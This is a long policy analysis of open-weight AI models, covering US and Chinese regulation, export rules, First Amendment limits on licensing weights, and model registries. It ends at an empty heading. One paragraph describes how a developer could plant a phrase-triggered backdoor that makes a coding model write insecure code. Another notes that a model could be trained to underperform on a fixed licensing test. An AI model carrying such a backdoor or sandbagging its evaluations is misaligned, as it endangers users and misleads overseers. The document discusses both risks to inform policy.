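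The industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed on 24 July. It had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), which also reports that Microsoft organised it and that OpenAI signed later. The letter never mentions China. Its signatories, including Nvidia, defend open weights in general and ask the government to fund computing power and shared training data, and to avoid early restrictions. They also ask officials not to treat all distillation as theft, and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial measures. A government could accept all of this and still restrict Chinese models, so the start-ups' letter addresses the dispute over those models more directly.

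Both groups and their opponents have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and start-ups save money by using cheap models. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to Chinese models, although OpenAI signed the industry letter. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, sided with the start-ups and said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop".

The administration then moved cautiously. The AI framework it published in August relied on voluntary cooperation with developers and left out open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not added any Chinese developer to the Entity List over the distillation claims.

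In October Anthropic said that new limits on its service had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. Zhou reports that Sacks saw such defences as reducing the need for the government to act.

In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and Kratsios's office had discussed a milder idea, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, whose customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, would be one of them. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) calls this a "name and shame" campaign and says it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would cost little and would tell customers something they may want to know. But a company that rents a merged model under a new name may not know which model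 it came from, and so may not know to disclose it.

### The November rule on computing power

The administration's main binding step by early December was the November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)

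The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the older controls require a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch elsewhere. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips that somebody else owned, in Malaysia for example. The November rule restricts this by requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre that rents significant computing power to companies headquartered in China.

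The threshold is a "total processing performance" of 12 million, as Morrison Foerster explains. A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed for three months, they would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. That many chips could fine-tune a large model or train a modest one, but would take far too long to train a frontier model.

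The rule restricts hosting less than training. The same chips have enough memory for nearly 40 copies of Kimi K3, or somewhat fewer once they also store users' requests. The threshold applies to a single data centre, or to several that are linked to share work. A developer might therefore stay below the threshold by renting fewer chips at each of several unconnected sites and serving customers from each. Training is harder to split up because the chips have to exchange data constantly.

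Data centres that already exceed the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shoppers see.

Moonshot and Z.AI are both headquartered in China, so the rule covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to either. How much the two companies will lose is hard to estimate, partly because Moonshot hasn't disclosed which chips it used to train Kimi K3. Feng, Chang and Shen report that Alibaba and Huawei chips can now run the model, but this doesn't show that those chips could have trained it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed another control in January, moving sales to China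 of some chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review.

The rule can't affect Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are already public, and any effect on later models will take months to appear. The rule could even encourage open releases, because a chip shortage makes it hard for a Chinese developer to serve its users while training its next model, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve them.

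### China's own choice

The Chinese government could limit these models more effectively than the US government could, by stopping their developers from publishing them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that China's government has this power, and infers that Chinese officials did not consider Kimi K3 or the earlier releases an unacceptable risk.

President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should encourage "open source and openness". Webster disagrees with observers who took this as a firm commitment to open weights, because Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed. China's rules on generative AI call for equal emphasis on development and security, and Webster concludes that the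 government has not yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

Open releases benefit China by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and pressuring American rivals to lower their prices. They may also bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. The attention they attract helps Chinese developers raise money and recruit.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to restrict open weights once dissidents can use them to get round censorship, although people often predict that it will. To reach many people in China, dissidents would still have to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts, and running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

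He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason. In August he could cite a US–UK assessment that rated the best Chinese models well behind American ones at hacking. That assessment is less reassuring now that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are out, because both have strong hacking abilities and attackers can use either against a Chinese bank as easily as an American one.

China also issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the framework evidently didn't end releases near the frontier. If Beijing does restrict releases, it could require a delay, as in Z.AI's handling of GLM-5.3, or let companies publish only models that are some months old. Officials could build on China's filing system for AI services.

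### Countries that rely on downloads

When he shared the industry letter, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that open models "enable sovereignty". A country that can't train a frontier model can keep using a downloaded one even if relations with the supplier's government break down, whereas foreign customers lost access to Claude Fable within hours of Washington's June order.

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open weights would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Much depends on what the ban covers. If the United States banned only the domestic use of Chinese models, a hospital in Brazil could keep its copy but might have to get the next one from ModelScope instead of Hugging Face, an American company. If the United States restricted the publication of American weights, the hospital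 would depend more heavily on China. If Beijing stopped releases as well, the hospital would still have a working model, but it would fall further behind each month.

Downloading a model therefore secures a country's access to that model but not to later ones. It also doesn't end the country's dependence on foreign hardware. Under the November rule, a Brazilian data centre needs the US government's permission to buy the chips for a large model, while an American cloud company can install them in São Paulo without a licence. The rule may reduce smuggling to China, but it also steers Brazil towards the foreign suppliers it hoped to avoid by using open weights.

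### The security case for limits

In a July 2026 letter, Senator Cotton's office cites a single report's estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The letter's example of Cursor, an American company, is more worrying. Cursor's coding agent is based on Kimi, a Chinese model, and defence contractors use the company's tools to write military software.

The common fear that China will collect users' data applies mainly to services hosted by Chinese companies. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run them without sending data to China.

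Hidden behaviour is a more serious concern for downloaded weights. A hostile developer could use the technique behind planted fingerprints to make a coding model write insecure software whenever a certain phrase appeared. Having more people test a model helps find ordinary faults, but testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to hit on it by chance, and nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. This doesn't show that Moonshot or any other Chinese developer has planted anything.

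Dependence is a slower risk. Cotton wants foreign customers to build on American models so that the United States can set standards and create "dependencies". Other countries have good reason to dislike that goal, but American companies that build on Chinese models could become dependent in the same way. The Chinese government could stop new releases or change their licence terms, and a company that had given up its other suppliers would have little time to find a replacement.

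Limits on ordinary businesses would do least against misuse. Criminals who want a model without safeguards won't obey a procurement rule or a disclosure duty, and a domestic ban might leave defenders with weaker tools than attackers. The case for limits is much stronger where a hidden fault could do great damage and the government is already the customer, as with Chinese models in weapons software, than where Airbnb uses Qwen to answer its guests.

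## Whether the US government may license publication

American developers can currently publish weights without government permission. Congress could require a licence for very capable models, but the law would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". No court has decided whether weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption code, a program that unlocked DVDs, and files for printing guns.

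### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order or rule that stops people from communicating something in advance. A court injunction against a newspaper is the classic example, and a requirement to get a licence before publishing is another. US courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, as Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how the government might approve AI models.

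Courts tolerate penalties after publication more than licensing before it, because the public gets to see the material and the government has to prove that the publisher broke the law. An official who issues licences can suppress something without proving anything, just by taking too long. Officials also have a reason to refuse, since people may blame them for harm from something they approved but will rarely notice what they blocked.

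In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government has seldom met that standard, but it did in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

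The usual preference for punishing publication afterward rather than blocking it beforehand is harder to defend when a model is dangerous, because a fine can't recall the copies and the person who misuses one may live beyond the reach of US courts. But *The Progressive* also shows that a restraint becomes pointless once similar information is public. If an American model were no more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download, the government would struggle to show that publishing it would cause irreparable damage.

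### The source-code cases

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and a paper describing it. The State Department refused him permission to publish either. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favour by two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. It expressed no view on object code, the form that machines run. It also objected that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and left applicants without proper court review.

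The decision is no longer binding. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled before they ruled, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Other courts still cite the decision's reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) concerned a professor who wanted to post encryption code online to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit, whose ruling is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary.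 The court sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met this standard.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld a ban on a website posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The court held that both source code and object code can be speech when one programmer shares them with another, but that instructions to a computer are not. The decision still binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and regulators can cite it to defend restrictions aimed at what code does.

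### Files for 3D-printed guns

The closest modern dispute concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers, and the company sued.

In February 2026 it lost in the Third Circuit, the appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code". Under the court's test, a judge has to consider:

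- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

The court dismissed the case because the company's complaint didn't explain what the files were or what they expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. The court therefore never considered whether the New Jersey law was a prior restraint, and it did not decide that gun files fall outside the First Amendment.

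The company's lawyers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, argue that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with *Junger*, under which a court considers a program's function only after accepting that it is speech. They also report that a federal court in Florida adopted the new test within about two weeks. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By 2 December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case.

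The company argued that its gun files are "mere information stores" that do nothing until someone adds software, a printer and materials. Model weights similarly do nothing without a program and a computer to run them. If the Supreme Court takes the case, its ruling could affect AI developers as much as gun makers.

### Weights as instructions

Rozenshtein argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. He concedes two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, and a limit on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. In 2024 he thought the second exception would rarely matter, because most people used hosted models. It matters more now, because many businesses depend on open weights.

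Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them and an automatic process sets them. Trevino and Nikolich's *Securing the Weights* (2026) also treats distributing weights as conduct.

This view fits *Bernstein* well, because the judges relied on evidence that cryptographers communicate in source code. It fits *Junger* less well, because the Sixth Circuit asked only whether source code can convey ideas about programming, and a researcher can learn a great deal about a model from its weights. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has objected that this reasoning would cover almost anything. For example, selling a padlock would count as speech because a padlock shows how padlocks work.

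Under the Third Circuit's test, First Amendment protection might depend on who publishes the weights and why. A university that releases a small model so that others can study its internal workings has a fairly good claim to be communicating, while a company that releases the same file to run customers' chatbots has a weaker one. Developers would therefore find it hard to know in advance whether a release was protected.

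### Weights as expression

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, starts by distinguishing the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. Paradis argues that a language model's weights represent a huge collection of human speech, and that people choose what goes into that collection. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

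Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech can be expressive, even when algorithms sort it. He also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its raw form, since the First Amendment protects the music on a compact disc even though nobody can read the marks on the disc.

The comparison is weaker than it appears, because a disc player reproduces a recording that someone chose to make, whereas a model produces sentences that its developer never saw and may disagree with. Paradis acknowledges that models transform their data far more than ordinary compression does, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference relevant. His point about editorial choice is stronger, particularly for a model that a developer has trained to express a political outlook, but it applies less to a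 model's ability to break into networks.

*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that what AI systems write is speech. Even if that is right, the weights that produce the text may not be speech. The government can apply ordinary safety rules to a printing press, even though it produces speech, but would have more trouble defending a rule that let only approved people own one.

### What the government would have to show

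| What a court decides | What the government must show |
|---|---|
| The release is not speech | The law is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim |
| The release is speech, but the rule targets what the model can do | The law meets intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley* |
| The release is speech, and the rule depends on what the model expresses | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard called strict scrutiny |
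| The government is banning a particular publication because of its content | The publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, or something close to it |

Paradis thinks laws on the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny. That seems too broad, because courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that don't depend on the content of speech, such as limits on concert volume. A threshold for training compute applies regardless of what a model expresses.

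A rule based on dangerous capabilities is harder to classify as content-neutral or content-based. Testing whether a model can break into a simulated network measures what it can do, but the result of testing whether it will write instructions for making a pathogen depends on the content of its answers. Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would apply strict scrutiny in the second case.

Some think a licensing requirement could still survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. However, that law covered help given to particular groups and left people free to speak independently. Publishing weights for everyone looks more like independent speech, so the precedent helps the government less than it first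 seems to.

### One application for a licence

Vagle takes a middle position, arguing that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech. Mark and Scher similarly advise lawmakers to assume that weights are strongly protected. This is sensible, because the safeguards would burden the government little if weights turn out not to be speech, and could keep courts from striking down the whole system if they are.

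Courts have developed these safeguards in cases about more ordinary permits. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), a case about a civil rights march, the Supreme Court required narrow, objective and definite criteria. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a challenge to film censorship, it required a quick decision and prompt court review, and said the censor had to go to court and prove its case. It later relaxed this last requirement for some business licences.

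Suppose a laboratory in Ohio wants to publish a coding model. Congress has passed a law requiring a licence for any model that can complete a specified set of simulated network attacks once someone has removed its safeguards. The application could proceed as follows:

1. On day 1, the laboratory gives the agency secure access to the weights, along with its own test results.
2. The agency runs the specified tests. It may refuse a licence only if the model passes the danger threshold and no equally capable model is already public.
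3. The agency has to decide by day 30. If it misses the deadline, the laboratory can publish.
4. If the agency refuses, it gives written reasons and has five days to ask a federal court to uphold the refusal.
5. The court rules by day 65, after hearing any dangerous details in private. The agency has to prove its case, and the laboratory can publish if it fails.

These deadlines are illustrations, since no court has said how long a government may hold back a model. Thirty days is probably enough for a first assessment, because the British and American institutes produced one for Kimi K3 in 11 days. A thorough biology test might take longer. An agency could ask a court for more time in a particular case, but an open-ended extension would defeat the purpose of the deadline.

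The criteria for refusing a release would be harder to write. Courts would probably strike down a law that let officials refuse any release "against the national interest", and they might also strike down one that relied on the "holistic judgment" in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI. A fixed test is safer in court, but a developer could train a model to do badly on it, and it would miss dangers that nobody had thought of.

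Narrow criteria also make it harder for officials to punish a company for its opinions. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports a 2026 ruling that the administration had tried to cut the company off from the federal government because of protected speech. That case did not concern model weights, but an official with broad discretion over licences could retaliate in the same way.

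Written safeguards would not be enough if officials ignored them. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who argue that safety laws can be constitutional, agree that a regulator could not reject all developers' safety certificates without reading them or set standards it knew nobody could meet.

The Commerce Department's "is informed" letters have almost none of these safeguards. The Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from the usual law on court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. So far this has mattered little for open weights, because the June 2026 order concerned hosted models and the export rules exclude published material. Harvard Law Review describes that exclusion as putting First Amendment values into the rules.

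### Gated access, registration and operators

If a developer chooses to give weights only to approved users, a rule on those transfers looks more like ordinary business regulation. The government could, for example, require identity checks without stopping anyone from speaking to the public. Researchers who exchange weights as part of their work would have a stronger claim that the rule restricts speech.

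A law that requires a developer to use gated access forbids open publication. The government could argue that vetted researchers can still get the model, which would help its case under intermediate scrutiny. That argument is much weaker if the vetting process excludes independent researchers or takes months.

Registration after release is easier to defend than a licence because the developer can publish without approval. A developer could still object to disclosing certain information in an official record. If officials could use an advance notice to block a release, a court would probably treat the notice as an application for a licence.

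Duties on people who run models are even further from prior restraint. A rule requiring hosts to keep security logs or cut off a customer who attacks a hospital regulates what hosts do, whether or not the weights are speech. A rule about which answers a model may give is legally riskier. Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

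## Registering models and deployments

Registration gives regulators someone to contact. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares it with company registration, which requires a company to name someone authorised to receive legal papers. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require a developer to get permission before publishing a model.

A government first has to decide what goes on the register. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is one model, but many companies can run it, and each can use it for several purposes.

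### Models, deployments and operators

A government could register models, deployments (particular uses of a model) or operators. The table shows one way to set up each register.

| | Model | Deployment | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer is about to release a model above a set threshold | Someone puts a model to a listed use, such as sorting job applications | Someone starts running large models, or running any model for customers |
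| Record | Developer, size, training compute, test results, file hashes, licence | Model and version, purpose, start date, contact | Legal name, address, responsible person, models in use |
| Who files | The developer | Whoever supplies or uses the system | The host or other operator |
| Who checks | A testing institute, which can download open weights | The regulator for that field | Inspectors, with help from cloud companies' records |
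| Failure to file | A fine, and removal from repositories | A fine, and an order to stop that use | A fine, and possibly an order to stop running the models |

New York City set up an early deployment register under a 2019 mayoral order. It covers tools that help city agencies make decisions with a material effect on the public. McKernon and colleagues report that each entry recorded the agency, the tool's name, purpose and function, and the date it came into use. The US programme for dangerous pathogens is mainly an operator register, because it lists the laboratories that hold them.

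A model register would have the fewest entries, but derivative models complicate it. Under a draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball, anyone who fine-tunes a model is the developer of the new version. If a model register used that definition, every hobbyist who uploads a fine-tuned model could have to register it. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full records only for the most capable members. That works for a company that controls the whole family, but with open weights, someone else may make the most capable member, and the original developer may never hear of it.

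A deployment register is the only kind of register that records what people use a model for. It also goes out of date fastest, because a company can replace one model with another in an afternoon without its customers noticing.

An operator register would be most useful after someone discovers a dangerous fault in a model. If a tester found one in GLM-5.3, a regulator with a list of its operators could warn them the same day, and they could stop running it.

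### Registration, evaluation and approval

Registration creates a record, evaluation tests the model, and approval lets an official decide whether a release may go ahead. A law can require any of these without the others. For example, a blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026 would make evaluation mandatory without giving the government power to block a model (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

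McKernon and colleagues want a register without licensing or mandatory safety standards. They argue that AI safety tests are too immature to decide who may release a model, and that a simple register would help governments learn enough to write better rules later. They say the register isn't meant as a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, tiered access and mandatory off-switches among the policies it could support, so a developer who fears those policies has some reason to resist the register too.

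Registration can also become approval in practice. If a developer can't publish a model until an office accepts its entry, and the office doesn't have to respond, the office can block publication. A law can prevent this by making the entry valid as soon as the developer submits it.

Even a record filed on release day can tell officials which model to test and whom to call.

### The 2024 registry design

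McKernon and colleagues propose national registers of frontier models, run directly by governments. Developers would register a model before deploying it and confirm or update the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

- the developer's basic details and whether the model is open-source
- its size, a general description of its architecture, and the hardware and computing power used to train it
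- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- the model's functions and the results of the developer's tests
- the security protecting the model, and how the developer monitors it after deployment

They would set the registration threshold just above the most capable models of 2024, so that it covers the next generation without requiring companies to register older models. They think capability tests would be the best basis for the threshold but were not yet good enough, so they suggest separate limits for size, compute and training data. Specialised models in fields such as biotechnology might need to be registered even if they fall below those limits.

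The last item on the list shows that the design suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer that publishes weights can describe its own server security and service monitoring, but it knows little about other people's copies. Six months later, it could truthfully confirm that its entry was accurate even if thousands of people were running versions with the safeguards removed. A register for open weights would need different fields, such as file hashes and secret prompts for recognising derivatives. Ball's draft defines one useful field, "distribution mode", which distinguishes downloadable weights, hosted access and models installed on a device.

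A developer that didn't register would pay a fine set as a percentage of its annual turnover. Third parties would also have to check that any frontier model they use is registered. McKernon and colleagues expect unregistered developers to lose sales to business customers as a result, which is plausible for a bank buying a hosted service. A hobbyist who downloads free weights is less likely to check, and the developer loses no sale if the hobbyist decides not to download them. A repository could check once for all its users and show the registration number beside the download button.

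### US law since 2024

In 2024, the closest thing to a federal register of AI models was a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order. Developers had to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to report who owned the weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law produces much of the information a register would hold but doesn't create a register. New York's RAISE Act comes closer because it requires large frontier developers, from January 2027, to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department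 of Financial Services. Illinois passed a frontier-model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The California and New York laws put these duties on the companies that train models. A host that only runs someone else's weights doesn't have to register under either law.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override all three states' laws on frontier developers. This has since become less likely, because the main federal proposals in December would not override stronger state laws.

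### Notification and the high-risk database in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate systems for models and deployments. For models, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute, or after the developer learns that it will. The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission decides. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk.

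This notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to publish, so they don't have to wait for an answer after notifying it.

Open-source developers are not exempt from notification. The Act excuses them from some paperwork, including technical documentation for regulators, if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and they publish the weights and basic information about it. But they lose these exemptions if the model poses systemic risk. Moonshot would therefore have to notify the Commission about any open-weight model it offers in the EU that is above the threshold.

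Few people who modify a model have to notify anyone. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the people who make the versions that most worry regulators don't have to file a new notice.

The second system is a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The company that supplies a system must register it before putting it on the market and provide contact details, the intended purpose, a short account of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems. Most entries will be public, but those for policing and migration will go into a closed section. McKernon and colleagues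 describe the database mainly as a contact directory, because other parts of the Act contain the safety requirements.

The 2026 amendments delayed the main high-risk rules for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then regulators will learn little from the database about how people use open-weight models. Open-source systems have to comply too if their use is high-risk.

Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and chats with it at home does not have to register anything under either system. A company that turns the same download into a tool for ranking job applicants will have to register it once the rules apply, even if it uses the tool only on its own applicants. Outsiders cannot see either use, so regulators may learn of the company's only if a rejected applicant complains or an employee reports it.

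### Filing and registration in China

China has two levels of control for generative AI services that it considers able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company that offers its own model to the public must file the service with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which passes the filing to the national office. The company submits a safety self-assessment, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and test questions. The technical standard for these assessments calls for at least 2,000 questions, and much of the testing concerns political content.

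In practice this is approval, because officials test the model and a service isn't supposed to open to the public until it has completed the process. China's older algorithm register, announced in 2021, is closer to ordinary registration. McKernon and colleagues explain that a company files its name, the field in which it uses the algorithm and a self-assessment within ten days of launch.

Products that directly use a model someone else has already filed go through a lighter process, called registration, with the provincial office alone. A typical example is a travel app that sends customers' questions to a filed chatbot model. The app must show the underlying model's name and filing number. This is a simple way to link a deployment to a model. It would also show which companies use Chinese AI, which the Trump administration's idea of mandatory disclosure is meant to reveal.

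By the end of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had counted 748 filed services and 435 registered products, up from 302 and 105 a year earlier. Registered products grew faster, which makes sense because far more companies can build on a model than can train one. The figures cover services open to the public, so they don't measure how many copies of a model people run.

A Chinese company that uses a downloaded model only for its own staff generally doesn't have to file it, because the rules cover services offered to the public. Webster describes these rules as unusually well developed for services hosted in China, especially on censorship and monitoring. He adds that developers build some political discipline into the weights before release. If a developer trains a model to pass the filing tests and publishes the same weights, the tests can affect each private copy until someone retrains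 it.

### The three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Obernolte introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to House committees. Trahan has since proposed a revised version without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, is still a discussion draft.

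*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What developers file | Who evaluates | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the July version, a yearly disclosure statement, safety reports and incident reports | Independent organisations | No general requirement, but the government could block a dangerous model |
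| MONITOR Act | At least a request for approval | Independent organisations | Required before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Government staff working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would register companies. A "large frontier developer" could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it had filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. The company would renew it every year, or sooner if it sold a model or the details changed materially. It would file the statement with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would publish a list of the companies that had filed.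 *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the Under Secretary's duties.

The developer would have to publish details of a model in a separate public report no later than the day of deployment. The report would cover the model's release date, its intended use, any general restrictions on it, and the results of tests for catastrophic risk. This section itself doesn't require the name of any model.

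Few companies would have to file a disclosure statement, because the requirement covers only large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. A start-up that fine-tunes Kimi K3 would fall far below these thresholds, as would a host that doesn't train models. The penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A company that spends $1 billion on AI could easily afford that, so publicity might deter it more. The section's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply.

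Several provisions of the July text cover open weights, although it never uses the phrase. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing the files. It also sensibly lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had hosted a model for six months and then chose to release the weights would therefore have to publish a new report before the release or on the same day.

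Another definition in the bill limits the arguments developers can make about added risk. It excludes harm from information only if similar information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer probably couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that Kimi K3 gives the same one. This would help prevent developers from using each release to justify the next.

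*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the July bill "a visibility bill at heart", although the bill also included an emergency power. Hashim and colleagues write that the revised FRONTIER Act is still the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system for advanced models, so its effect on open weights would depend on how it defines a release. If publishing files counts, the act would directly raise the prior-restraint problem. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is clearer about open weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would forbid deployment, including open-source release, unless the developer took part in a federal testing programme and handed over its weights and training data on request. U.S. Congress' *Artificial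 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) presents the programme mainly as a way to collect evidence for later rules, but a developer that refused to take part could not publish its model.

The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and therefore before the companies release any weights. This would be hard to apply to Moonshot or Z.AI, because China is unlikely to let American officials work inside Chinese laboratories.

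Timing is another weakness. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors are still asking for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states go further.

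### Which deployments a register could see

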